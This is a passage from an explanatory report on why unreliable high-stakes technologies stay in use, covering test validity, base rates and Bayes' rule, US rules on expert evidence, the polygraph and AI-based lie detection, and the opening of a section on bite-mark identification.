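# Why unreliable technologies stay in use where the stakes are high, and what this means for AI

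## How the reliability of a test is measured, and how courts judge it

Courts, police forces, employers and hospitals use technical tests to settle questions that people answer badly on their own, such as whether a suspect is lying, whose teeth left a mark, or whether someone set a fire on purpose. Some of these tests work well, but others stayed in use for years or decades on little evidence, in several cases after researchers had shown that they did not do what their makers or practitioners claimed. The polygraph, or lie detector, is the best known. Other examples are bite-mark and hair comparison, the chemical matching of bullets, rules of thumb for recognising arson, fake bomb detectors, cheap roadside drug tests and the British Post Office's accounting software, Horizon. Two recent cases involve AI: facial recognition in police work, and an algorithm that warns hospitals of sepsis, a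 life-threatening reaction to infection.

These machines differ widely, but with each of them a person can lose their liberty, job, savings or health because of a result, and the people who act on the result seldom learn whether it was right. For example, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a National Research Council review for the US government, notes that an agency that rejects applicants who fail a polygraph never sees how they would have behaved in the job. A wrongly convicted defendant who protests his innocence sounds much like a guilty one who does the same. Users therefore learn little about a test's accuracy from long experience with it, so someone has to measure that accuracy directly.

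### Validity, repeatability and ground truth

Repeatability, which statisticians call reliability, means that a test gives the same result when it is repeated on another day or by another operator. Validity means that the test measures what it claims to measure. A repeatable test can still be invalid. For example, a bathroom scale gives highly repeatable readings, but they don't show whether someone is lying. Judges and rules of evidence use "reliable" to mean something much closer to validity, which causes some confusion.

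Checking a test's validity requires ground truth, an independently established fact to compare with the test's answer. Researchers can easily arrange this in a laboratory by telling some volunteers to commit a mock theft and then seeing whether the examiner can identify them, but the experiment is less realistic because volunteers have little to lose. Field studies use real cases, which often lack ground truth. The National Research Council found that field studies of the polygraph frequently had no clear independent record of who had lied, that they counted cases whose outcome the examination itself had influenced, and that some examiners already knew the evidence against the person being tested. It judged that such studies very probably overstate accuracy. A blind test, in which the operator does not know the right answer, removes the last of these problems.

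A study can also measure a test's accuracy against the wrong outcome. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of software that predicts which defendants will reoffend. Developers often train it on records of re-arrest. But police arrest members of some racial groups more often than others, even for crimes that the groups commit at similar rates, so a model that predicts arrests accurately can still be quite inaccurate about crime.

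A test that works well in one setting may not work as well in another. External validation checks for this by having people other than the maker test the system on data it was not built from. Scientists also want a theory of how a test works, because without one the evidence covers only the conditions of the trials. An airport operator who understands how materials show up in an X-ray image has some grounds for confidence about detecting a weapon hidden in a way that no trial has covered.

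### Why an accurate test can be wrong about most of the people it flags

Two numbers describe how a yes-or-no test performs. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition, such as sepsis or a history of spying, whom the test flags. The false positive rate is the share of people without the condition whom it flags. A third number, the base rate, describes the group being tested and is the share of that group who have the condition.

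Someone who has to act on a flag needs a fourth number, the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who really have the condition. It follows from the other three. Suppose *N* people take a test with sensitivity *s* and false positive rate *f*, and the base rate is *b*. Then *bN* people have the condition, and the test flags *sbN* of them. The remaining *(1 − b)N* do not have it, and the test flags *f(1 − b)N* of those. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags, *N* cancels:

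**positive predictive value = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))**

This is Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of the evidence given a hypothesis into the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence.

Take an invented prison with 1,000 staff, of whom 10 smuggle in phones. The governor buys a test that is right 90 percent of the time, about smugglers and honest staff alike. It flags 9 of the 10 smugglers. It also flags 99 of the 990 honest employees. Of the 108 people under suspicion, 9 are guilty, a positive predictive value of one in twelve. The seller has told no lie, since the test gave the right answer about 900 people out of 1,000. (A machine that simply cleared everyone would have been right about 990, which suggests how little "percent correct" is worth as a measure.)

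Most of the flags are wrong because the base rate is low: few of the staff are smugglers. If half of them were, the same test would flag 450 guilty people and 50 innocent ones, and nine flags in ten would be right. When the base rate is below 10 percent, most of the people this test flags are innocent. For nine flags in ten to be right in the original prison, with sensitivity unchanged, the maker would have to cut the false positive rate from 10 percent to about 0.1 percent. So a test that helps detectives assess a suspect they already have other evidence against may be close to useless for screening a whole workforce.

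A positive result from an unreliable test can still be useful as an investigative lead, which is a reason to look further but not enough to justify an arrest or a dismissal. If there is no independent way to check the lead, however, the test result in practice decides the outcome. Doctors also use imperfect tests to decide whom to examine further. But the National Research Council observed that when doctors screen for rare conditions, they have either a far more accurate test than the polygraph or a better follow-up test for people who screen positive.

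### The accuracy index

Most tests produce a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which a score is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but also flags more innocent people, and raising it does the reverse. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, named by engineers working on radar and sonar, plots the share of true cases caught against the share of other cases wrongly flagged at every possible threshold. The area under the curve is the accuracy index, which papers on medical and AI systems usually call the AUC.

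The index is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, with ties counting half. An index of 0.5 means that the scores are no better than random guessing, and 1.0 means that some threshold separates the two groups perfectly.

The National Research Council examines a test with an index of 0.8 at a "suspicious", a "balanced" and a "friendly" threshold. The last two columns below show positive predictive values calculated from its figures.

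| Threshold | True cases caught | Others wrongly flagged | Flags that are correct, base rate 50% | Flags that are correct, base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 88% | 50% | 64% | 1.7% |
| Balanced | 72.5% | 27.5% | 72.5% | 2.6% |
| Friendly | 50% | 12% | 81% | 4.0% |

All three rows describe the same test with the same index, so a hospital or police force that knows only that the index is 0.8 can't tell how many false alarms to expect. Where to set the threshold is a policy choice about which mistakes are worse. The council's committee talked to US agencies that ran polygraph programmes and found little awareness that anyone was making such a choice.

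### Validity and utility

A test can benefit its users whether or not it is valid. People who believe that lie detectors work may confess when faced with one, or never apply for a job that requires one. The National Research Council called this benefit "utility" and thought the polygraph probably had some. It also insisted that utility comes from what people believe about a procedure and is separate from the procedure's accuracy.

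Users easily confuse the two. Of the first 2,000 people tested in the US Department of Energy's polygraph screening programme, 85 showed a "significant response", and the department cleared all of them after they admitted to minor lapses, such as indiscreet "pillow talk". Some officials took the 85 admissions as proof that the test was highly accurate. But if the aim was to catch spies, these were 85 false alarms, unless some of the employees were hiding something more serious. If the aim was to catch any lapse at all, the officials needed to know how many employees who passed would have admitted to something under the same questioning, and they had no such figure. Many people told the committee that almost everyone with a security clearance has broken some minor rule. The admissions may well show that questioning works, but they don't show how much the polygraph contributed.

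A weak test that is useful in this way can still do harm. An agency that trusts it may relax its other precautions and may lose good employees to false accusations. The test is also useful only while people believe in it, which gives an agency some reason not to want a rigorous trial.

### How American courts screen expert evidence

Most of the forensic cases come from the United States, where a judge can keep an expert's evidence from the jury. Lawyers call this the question of admissibility, and American courts have decided it in two main ways.

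The older standard for admitting scientific evidence comes from a murder case, *Frye v. United States* (1923). James Alphonso Frye's lawyers wanted to call William Moulton Marston, a psychologist who used a blood-pressure test for deception, a forerunner of the polygraph. The trial judge refused, and the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the refusal because the technique had not won "general acceptance" among scientists in the field. The historian Jill Lepore notes in *On Evidence* (2015) that the opinion is 669 words long and never mentions Marston. The *Frye* rule dominated American courts for seventy years and still applies in several states.

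Under the *Frye* test of general acceptance, a judge could more or less count heads, as the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for federal judges, puts it. The judge does not need to understand the science, but it is hard to decide whose acceptance should count. If the relevant field consists of people who practise the technique for a living, general acceptance is close to guaranteed.

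The Supreme Court gave the newer answer in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a suit over whether the anti-nausea drug Bendectin had caused birth defects. It held that the Federal Rules of Evidence, in force since 1975, had not adopted general acceptance as the sole test, and that trial judges must satisfy themselves that scientific testimony is reliable. The Court offered a flexible list of things to consider:

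- whether anyone has tested the technique, or could
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication
- its known or potential rate of error
- whether standards control how experts carry it out
- whether the field generally accepts it

Chief Justice Rehnquist, dissenting in part, objected that this would turn judges into "amateur scientists". *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) later allowed judges to exclude an opinion when the gap between it and the data is so wide that only the expert's say-so connects them. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the duty to experts who rely on experience or technical skill. The Court also noted in *Kumho* that general acceptance proves nothing when the discipline itself is unreliable, and gave astrology as an example.

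*Daubert* made the error rate a factor for judges to consider but did not specify which error rate. For the invented prison test, the false positive rate, the share of smugglers missed, and the share of all answers that are wrong are each 10 percent, while the share of accusations that are wrong is 92 percent. A judge who asks for "the rate of error" could be given any of these figures, and the *Daubert* factors do not include the base rate.

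In 2000 the rule-makers wrote the doctrine into Rule 702 of the Federal Rules, which governs expert testimony. Many courts still left weaknesses in an expert's data, or in how the expert had applied a method, for the jury to weigh. *Daubert* had supported this approach by describing cross-examination as the proper way to attack "shaky but admissible" evidence. The current version in the U.S. Code, *Rule 702* (2023), explicitly requires whoever offers the expert to show the court that, "more likely than not", the testimony rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods and the opinion reliably applies those methods to the case. The official note adds that forensic experts should avoid claiming absolute certainty when their method is subjective, and that judges should obtain an estimate of the error rate where possible.

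Reformers had wanted more than the 2023 amendment delivered. In *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts for the rules committee, describes proposing a separate rule for forensic science. It would have required empirical studies showing that a method is repeatable, reproducible and accurate for its intended use, which is nearly the scientific definition of a valid test. The committee rejected the proposal. Members doubted that "forensic" could be defined clearly, and they disliked singling out disciplines that the Justice Department supported. The department also opposed an explicit ban on overstated conclusions, and Capra himself describes the change that was adopted as subtle.

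The standards themselves have limits, apart from how well judges have applied them. The party offering an expert has to show that the method is reliable, which is easier than showing that the conclusion is correct. Judges need not examine reliability unless the other side objects. The rule also covers only testimony in court, so it does little for people who plead guilty because of a test result, lose a security clearance, or are in the hospital when an alarm fails to sound.

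Another gap concerns software results presented without an expert to vouch for them. The UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* sets out a draft rule that would hold such results to the Rule 702 standard. In June 2026 the committee in charge sent the draft back for more study, according to *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, by the law firm Proskauer. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) says the rule could not take effect for more than three years.

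### The choice of cases

All of these cases had high stakes for the people judged, and each left a public record of trials, audits or inquiries from which outsiders could work out how the technology performed. Such records usually exist because something went wrong badly enough for someone to investigate, so these cases over-represent known failures. They cannot show how often an unreliable technology becomes entrenched, meaning it stays in use after its users have strong evidence against it.

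Including cases that turned out better partly offsets this. The FBI stopped matching bullets by their lead, and facial recognition algorithms have become far more accurate since police first adopted them. Comparing technologies that institutions repaired or dropped with those they kept may reveal something about causes, though it cannot give a rate. Tests that nobody has checked against ground truth are harder to correct for, because they cannot show up as known failures and there is no good way to estimate how many are in use.

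## The polygraph and its automated successors

Two reviews for the US government, twenty years apart, found too little evidence to support screening employees with a polygraph. Most American courts refuse to admit its results as evidence, and in 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using it. Federal agencies still use it to vet staff and to look for people who leak to journalists. The Pentagon has also funded research on software to detect lying from a person's eyes, voice, face or choice of words. Most of these newer methods share the polygraph's main weakness, which is the inference from a bodily reaction to a lie.

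### How an examiner scores a polygraph

A polygraph records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and the skin's electrical conductivity, which rises with sweating. Marcel Bassett works for the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), the Pentagon agency that vets people for security clearances, and once volunteered as a practice subject for trainee examiners. In *DCSA polygraph, a step closer to a more trusted workforce*, Bassett (2025) describes a quiet room, a clicking mouse and the feel of his heartbeat under the arm cuff.

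None of these readings means much alone, because some people sweat and startle far more easily than others. Examiners therefore compare one person's reactions to different questions. In the comparison-question test, as the National Research Council describes it, the examiner asks "relevant" questions about the matter under investigation, such as whether the person broke into a particular house. The examiner also asks "comparison" questions about vaguer misdeeds, such as "Have you ever stolen anything?" In one version, the examiner uses a long interview beforehand to steer people towards answering no to these, assuming that most who do so are lying. In another, the examiner tells them to lie. In theory, innocent people react more strongly to the comparison questions, and guilty people to the relevant ones.

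Bell, Raskin and colleagues (1999) describe the Utah method, a common way of scoring polygraph charts. Each time the examiner asks a relevant question, every channel gets a score from +3 to −3. The score is positive if the reaction to a nearby comparison question was larger, negative if the reaction to the relevant question was larger, and zero if they were about equal. Suppose a burglary suspect sweats much more at the question about the break-in (−2), his blood pressure rises slightly more (−1), and his breathing and the blood flow in his finger show no difference. His score for that question is −3, and if he reacts the same way on three rounds of questions, his total is −9. The examiner compares the total with preset thresholds and records the result as truthful, deceptive or inconclusive.

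Numerical scoring makes two examiners more likely to score the same chart the same way, but this repeatability doesn't make the test valid. The National Research Council pointed out that if nobody knows the best way to score a chart, more precise instructions may only lead every examiner to make the same mistake.

### Why a strong reaction does not show that someone is lying

The suspect with a score of −9 may have reacted to the question about the break-in because he did it, or because he is innocent and terrified that nobody will believe him. The scoring works only if innocent people are at least as worried by the comparison question as by the relevant one, which is easy to doubt. The National Research Council gives the example of a weapons scientist who is asked "Have you committed espionage?" and then "Have you ever taken something that did not belong to you?" A loyal scientist could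 easily react more to the first question, since a wrong result could end a career. The council found no mock-crime study that had independently checked whether truthful people find the comparison questions at least as stimulating as the relevant ones.

No bodily reaction is unique to lying. Fear, anger, embarrassment, the memory of an earlier false accusation and an innocent witness's memory of a violent crime can all produce the same reactions as lying. Some groups may be more likely than others to fail while telling the truth. The National Research Council reported that in one set of 1,141 training examinations at the Defense Department's polygraph school, truthful African American examinees failed significantly more often than truthful white ones. Nobody had published a report on those data, and a later set of 375 tests showed no reliable difference in accuracy by race. The council considered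 the subject barely studied.

The Intercept (2023) quoted Meijer, a critic of lie detection tests, who said that measured emotion could mean a person was lying, or was telling the truth and "really stressed and nervous about not being believed". Warner, who defended the tests, answered that without some correlation between bodily changes and deception, nobody could tell liars from truthful people at all. Warner is right about the correlation, which laboratory evidence supports, but tests based on it can still raise many false alarms. Without a tested theory of why liars react as they do, nobody can predict how well the correlation will hold for other people, questions or stakes.

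Another format, the concealed information test, avoids part of the problem. The examiner asks about details known only to investigators and people who were there, such as which of five windows the burglar used. An innocent person has no reason to react most to the right window, so the chance of doing so is about 1 in 5, and the chance of doing so on all of five such questions is about 1 in 3,125. Studies of this format had a median accuracy index of 0.88, against 0.85 for comparison-question tests, but the difference was not statistically significant. The test is little help in screening employees, because an agency that doesn't know whether any spying has taken place has no secret details to ask about.

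### What the 2003 review found

The Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, paid for the National Research Council's review. The committee based its accuracy estimates on 57 studies, all of which concerned specific incidents, usually mock crimes. The 52 sets of laboratory results from these studies covered 3,099 examinations, mostly of students, military trainees and other volunteers. The median accuracy index for the laboratory results was 0.86, and the middle half lay between 0.81 and 0.91. Seven sets of field results had a median of 0.89. An index of 0.86 does not mean that 86 percent of the answers were right.

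Among the studies in which about 10 percent of truthful people failed the test, the share of liars caught ran from 43 percent to 100 percent, a range the committee could not explain. Accuracy was no better in newer studies than in older ones. The committee concluded that specific-incident tests could separate lies from truth "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection", as long as the people tested had not been trained to beat them. It thought real-world accuracy was almost certainly lower than these studies suggested, partly because medical tests usually do worse in general use than in their first trials.

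There was much less evidence on screening. When an examiner has no particular incident to ask about, the relevant questions become as vague as the comparison questions, and the employee may not know what counts as a truthful answer. Someone who once talked too freely about work at dinner might wonder whether that was an unauthorised disclosure. The only study of real screening covered 769 applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport. Examiners asked about matters such as traffic convictions, bankruptcies and recent marijuana use. The results corresponded to an index of 0.81, but the study fell short of the committee's minimum standard of quality.

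The Defense Department's own polygraph school had also tried to validate the Test of Espionage and Sabotage, which the Department of Energy used. One of its studies reported an index of 0.90, but the design left some of the test's errors out of the results. The researchers had told volunteers playing spies to confess as soon as an examiner confronted them. When an examiner wrongly flagged a truthful volunteer, further questioning followed, and the researchers could drop that person if it turned up an innocent explanation. They did not look for similar reasons to drop the correctly identified spies.

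In several screening studies, examiners could often tell which people were lying but not which of their answers were lies. In practice, an examiner who sees a suspicious reaction may concentrate on the wrong question. A spy could then admit to something minor, satisfy the examiner and go back to work.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The National Research Council calculated how even a good test would perform in a security agency, using an imaginary workforce of 10,000 people that includes 10 spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, higher than it thought the polygraph could achieve in the field. The last column shows the positive predictive value, calculated from the Council's figures.

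| Threshold | Spies who fail | Innocent people who fail | Spies who pass | Failures who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 | 4.9% |

With the first threshold, investigators would have 1,606 suspects and no way to tell from the polygraph which eight were spies. The second threshold classifies more than 99.5 percent of employees correctly, but eight of the ten spies pass. A less accurate test, with an index of 0.86, would have to flag roughly 2,500 innocent people to catch eight spies. This estimate assumes that the scores of liars and truthful people follow two bell curves of equal width, which is the model the committee used for its other estimates.

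The National Academies announced the review in a press release, *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002). In it, Stephen Fienberg, the statistician who chaired the committee, said that "national security is too important to be left to such a blunt instrument."

In practice, agencies seemed to prefer the second kind of threshold. In 8,784 counterintelligence tests, the Defense Department reported significant reactions or substantive admissions from 290 people, or 3 percent. The FBI tested about 700 employees after discovering that its agent Robert Hanssen had spied for Moscow. Its director told reporters that fewer than 1 percent had results the bureau could not resolve. The National Research Council thought that if Hanssen had taken three such tests during his 15 years of spying, he would probably have passed without using any tricks.

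People can deliberately change every reaction that a polygraph measures by tensing muscles or doing mental exercises, and in some laboratory experiments this has let liars pass. Examiners say they can spot these countermeasures, but the committee found little evidence on whether they can. It also noted that hostile intelligence services have the most reason to practise them, so the test may work least well on the spies it is meant to catch.

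### The case for the polygraph

The American Polygraph Association, the largest body of American examiners, puts accuracy at 80 to 98 percent. It cites 80 research projects since 1980, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009). The association concedes that most of these projects concerned specific incidents and that there is little evidence about screening, which it attributes to a lack of research funding. But it argues that screening tests measure the same bodily reactions and rest on the same psychology as tests about specific incidents, so it sees no reason to expect a large drop in accuracy.

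For specific incidents, this claim is surprisingly close to the council's findings. The dispute is mostly about screening, where the width of the range matters a great deal. If the test were right 98 percent of the time about spies and loyal employees alike, it would catch nearly all 10 spies among the 10,000 employees and wrongly flag about 200 other people. Many would think it worthwhile for an agency to investigate 210 people to find them. At 80 percent, the test would catch eight spies and flag about 2,000 innocent employees. To justify screening on grounds of accuracy, the association would need evidence that the polygraph performs near the top of the range when the questions are vague and real spies are trying to pass. It has not produced any. The CIA has cited classified research in the test's favour, but the congressional Office of Technology Assessment, which conducted the earlier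 of the two reviews in 1983, did not examine that research.

A stronger argument for the polygraph is that it prompts confessions and acts as a deterrent. Security officials at several agencies told the National Research Council that the polygraph was far more useful than background checks for uncovering conduct that disqualified people from sensitive work. The Office of Technology Assessment had found that National Security Agency staff who decided on clearances cared more about what people admitted during the test than about their scores. Some examiners begin with a demonstration meant to impress the person being tested, who picks a playing card, denies having picked it, and then watches the examiner identify it from the chart.

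The council accepted that the polygraph was probably of some use in this way. But it could not tell how much of the benefit came from the machine's accuracy and how much from its reputation, because nobody had measured what the test added to the other information an agency collects. It also found surprisingly little research on deterrence. A test can deter some spies and still be worthless for detecting those who are not deterred and do not confess, who are probably the most dangerous.

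The committee worried more about the false security that comes from trusting the test too much. Its members met officials at several agencies, including the FBI, who thought that passing a polygraph cleared a person of suspicion, even though almost everyone passes and a pass is therefore very little evidence about a person. *The Limits of the Polygraph*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology by people who had worked on the review, reported that many officials believed current tests would find most of the spies in sensitive posts and that experienced examiners could easily spot countermeasures. According to the article, the evidence contradicts both beliefs.

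### Courts, private employers and the Department of Energy

The courts were the first to limit the polygraph. In 1923, the court in *Frye* excluded evidence from its forerunner, and many state courts still exclude polygraph results automatically. Some make an exception when both sides agree before the test to accept the outcome. This exception is odd, as *Issues in Science and Technology* points out, because the parties are gambling on evidence that does not yet exist, and their agreement does not make the test more accurate. New Mexico leaves the decision to the trial judge. Massachusetts judges may admit the results if the examiner has first shown proficiency. Federal judges have had more discretion since *Daubert* but still nearly always exclude polygraph results.

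In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld a rule barring polygraph evidence from military trials because scientists remained deeply divided about the test. Edward Scheffer, an airman whose urine had tested positive for methamphetamine, had wanted to tell his court-martial that he had passed a polygraph. In his dissent, Justice Stevens pointed out that the government's defense of the ban was inconsistent with the Defense Department's use of polygraphs to vet its own people.

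Excluding polygraph results from trials did not protect job applicants. Congress addressed this in the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, which bars most private employers from requiring or suggesting a lie detector test, or punishing anyone who refuses one. Writing in the law's first year, Cross (1989) estimated in *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* that it would eliminate 85 percent of existing tests. Industries worried about employee theft had opposed the bill, and the Justice Department had opposed it on federalism grounds. The American Polygraph Association had wanted training standards for examiners instead.

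The law has large exceptions. The Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #36* (2008) explains that it does not apply to federal, state or local governments. Private employers may still test people they reasonably suspect of involvement in a specific loss, as well as applicants for certain security and pharmaceutical jobs. But the law defines lie detectors broadly, to include voice stress analysers and any similar mechanical or electrical device used to judge a person's honesty, and the private-sector exceptions allow only polygraphs. The 1988 law would therefore probably prohibit a company from screening American job applicants with an AI lie detector. It did not cover written honesty questionnaires, and Cross reported that employers were already turning to them.

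Unusually for a government agency, the Department of Energy cut back its polygraph screening. It had begun screening only in 1999, after intelligence reports suggested that China had stolen secrets from its weapons laboratories, and it started with about 800 people. Congress ordered it to test far more, although the energy secretary said 800 were enough. Scientists at the laboratories objected strongly. In 2001 Congress changed course and told the department to design a new programme that took account of the National Research Council's forthcoming review.

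The department first responded to that review in April 2003, when Secretary Spencer Abraham proposed to keep the existing screening rules. He said they were compatible with the findings because the department used results only to prompt further investigation. Senators Pete Domenici and Jeff Bingaman, who held senior positions on the committee that oversaw the department, objected. By September, the deputy secretary was recommending deep cuts to the screening. A rule issued in 2006 ended screening without a specific cause, except for random tests. The Congressional Research Service reports that the department expected to test between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2006 and 2007. More than 20,000 would have been subject to testing under Abraham's plan. The figures are not strictly comparable, since being subject to testing is not the same as taking a test, but the reduction was plainly large. Employees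 still had to take a polygraph if another agency required one for a joint assignment.

### Why federal vetting kept the test

Neither the courts nor Congress had stopped security agencies from testing their own staff, and the National Research Council could only advise them. It had said that agencies should use a failed screening test, if at all, only to trigger an investigation. This advice was loose enough that both Abraham's proposal and the much smaller programme that replaced it could be presented as following it.

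Running the tests every day gave officials what they saw as good reasons to continue. Admissions made during a test are recorded as successes, while spies who pass go unnoticed unless someone catches them another way. The polygraph is also cheap compared with a full background investigation, and the council had found no alternative that worked better. After the Hanssen case embarrassed the FBI, a commission led by the bureau's former director, William Webster, recommended more polygraph testing without taking a position on whether the polygraph could detect lies.

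The harm was less visible, although not always small. The Webster commission itself noted that the CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases. These officers were in practice suspended, some for years, which had what the commission called "a devastating effect on morale".

In spring 2025, the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and the Defense Department were all using polygraphs to look for people who leaked information, according to Michigan Public's *The FBI and other agencies are using polygraphs to find leakers* (2025). Loving (2026), in *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests*, relays a *New York Times* report that investigators tested officers and civilians in August 2026 over leaks to journalists, including leaks about a munitions shortage caused by the war with Iran. CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive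 information* reports that those tested included some of the highest-ranking US military officials. The Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior officer, has about 1,500 to 2,000 members, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *50 US Military Officials Face Lie Detector Tests Over Leaks* (2026).

The polygraph suits a leak inquiry better than routine screening, because examiners can ask about a definite act and leaking is more common than spying. Even so, suppose one of the 50 was the source and the test had an accuracy index of 0.8 with a balanced threshold. The test would have a little over a 70 percent chance of flagging the source, and it would also flag about 13 colleagues on average. Investigators would still need phone records or other evidence to identify the source.

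### Software that looks for lies in voices, faces and eyes

Developers first applied software to the polygraph's charts. In principle, a computer could combine the readings more consistently than a human examiner, and supporters of the polygraph say software has improved accuracy. A National Research Council committee tried to check the most advanced system of the time, from the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University. The laboratory supplied a working copy of the program but not enough detail to verify how it was built and tested, saying that material was proprietary or unfinished. The committee concluded that nobody had yet shown convincingly that such programs outperform human scorers.

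Meanwhile, the Pentagon was expanding its interest beyond the polygraph. A directive described in FAS's *DoD Adds "Credibility Assessment" to Polygraph Program* (2007) adopted the term "credibility assessment" for any existing or potential technique that uses bodily or behavioural measures to judge truthfulness. Soon afterwards, the Pentagon decided to give hand-held lie detectors to troops in Afghanistan, according to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. Fienberg called this "a mockery of what we advocated".

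Voice stress analysis, an older alternative to the polygraph, uses software to detect changes in the voice that its makers attribute to the strain of lying. In a study for the US Justice Department published in 2007, Kelly Damphousse and colleagues at the University of Oklahoma tested two popular programs in a county jail. They asked 319 recently arrested people about their drug use and checked the answers against urine tests. Most field studies of lie detection have no such check. Police departments were buying the programs to detect lies, but the programs flagged only about 15 percent of the people who had lied, along with about 8.5 percent of those who had told the truth. However, only about 14 percent of the people interviewed lied about recent drug use, compared with about 40 percent in an earlier survey of arrestees without the device. The comparison is not a randomised experiment,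 but it fits the idea that people are more honest when they believe a machine can catch them, even if it can't.

iBorderCtrl, a research project that the European Union funded from 2016 to 2019, brought automated analysis of faces to European borders. Travellers would sit at home in front of a webcam and answer questions from an animated border guard, while software looked for tiny facial movements that supposedly accompany lying. In an early test, James O'Shea and colleagues had 32 volunteers answer questions about the contents of a suitcase, some truthfully and some not, and the software classified roughly three-quarters of answers correctly (*Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing*, 2018). The sample was very small, and people lying on instruction may not move their faces as smugglers do.

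Even if the result held up at a real border, the software would be of little use there. If 1 percent of travellers were lying and the software classified 75 percent of both liars and honest travellers correctly, only about 3 percent of the travellers it flagged would be liars. The journalists Ryan Gallagher and Ludovica Jona reported in 2019 that when Jona tried the system at the Serbian-Hungarian border, it classified four of her 16 honest answers as false. Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, sued for documents about the project, some of which the EU's research agency had withheld to protect the developers' commercial interests. He won access to part of the material in 2021 and lost an appeal for the rest in 2023.

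EyeDetect, made by the Utah company Converus, measures the pupils and eye movements of people answering questions on a screen. The idea came from psychologists at the University of Utah, among them John Kircher, who co-wrote the 1999 paper on polygraph scoring. *Lyin' Eyes* (2012), by Anne Cook, Kircher and colleagues, describes two laboratory experiments in which volunteers either committed a mock crime or only learned about it, then read and answered statements about it. The pupils of the guilty volunteers widened more at statements they answered falsely, but they spent less time reading those statements. A formula combining these measures correctly classified 85 percent of the participants. The polygraph achieves similar accuracy in the same kind of laboratory experiment, so the same doubts apply to using EyeDetect for screening.

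The Pentagon has since tried the method outside the laboratory. Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon’s vetting modernization* traces the work through budget documents. By 2022 the Defense Intelligence Agency was testing EyeDetect on people in specialised training. The results were mixed, but the programme continued. The credibility assessment centre of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) commissioned a government-owned scoring algorithm from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and Congress added $3 million in fiscal 2023. The University of Maryland and Texas A&M University then took on field trials, using questions relevant to the border with Mexico. Biometric Update gives no accuracy figures for any of these trials. DCSA says it uses rigorous scientific methods and will give the results to decision makers. The fiscal 2026 budget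 still mentions collecting EyeDetect data but lists no new money for it.

Continuing after mixed results can be reasonable, since a better algorithm might help and field trials are the way to find out. But if an agency publishes neither the accuracy nor the test design, outsiders will find it very hard to tell whether the new device is better than the old one.

### The EU AI Act and the Pentagon's plans in 2026

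The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers this kind of technology in its rules on emotion recognition, which it defines as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data such as a face or voice. The preamble expresses serious concern about the scientific basis of such systems. Since February 2025 the Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban does not extend to police and border authorities. The Act lists "polygraphs and similar tools" among their high-risk uses of AI, for which it requires measures such as risk management, documented accuracy and human oversight.

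A European employer that used software to read nervousness in its workers' faces would therefore break the law, while a border force could in principle use something like iBorderCtrl if it met the requirements. Software that examines only what a person writes would generally not count as emotion recognition under the Act, since plain text is not biometric data. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so, like the American law of 1988, it gives the least protection to people whom security agencies vet.

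As recently as July 2026, the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency was preparing AI tools to estimate how trustworthy people are by analysing text, voices and faces. Sternstein (2026) reports this in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*, based on declassified presentation slides and earlier official statements. National security lawyers, scientists and auditors of AI systems told her there was no good evidence that such tools could recognise deception. They objected partly because deception means knowingly saying something false, so a program would have to detect what a speaker believed as well as how the speaker sounded.

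When Sternstein asked the agency about these criticisms, it replied that active research for its "Modernizing Polygraph" project did not include generative AI, large language models, the coding of facial expressions, or the analysis of voices or fleeting "micro-expressions". It said it would keep watching these technologies in case they became useful. The agency did not say whether it had also excluded another kind of model described in the slides, which searches speech and writing for patterns of "deceptive" language. Such a model might avoid the polygraph's difficulty with frightened but honest people, since it need not measure the body. But its developers would still need a large collection of statements by real applicants, independently verified as true or false, and security agencies have never had one for the polygraph.

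## Bite-mark identification

American courts kept most polygraph results from juries, but from the mid-1970s they let dentists testify that a mark on a victim's skin came from a particular suspect's teeth. The Innocence Project, whose lawyers represent wrongly convicted prisoners, links bite-mark evidence to at least 42 wrongful convictions and indictments (*What to Know About Charles McCrory*, 2022, updated August 2026). Nobody knows how many convictions relied on bite marks in total, so an error rate can't be calculated from this count.

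Identifying a dead body from dental records is much more reliable than identifying a biter from a bite mark, because the dentist can compare X-rays of the whole mouth. A biter usually leaves marks from only the front teeth, in skin that stretches, swells and heals.

### How a dentist compares a mark with a suspect's teeth

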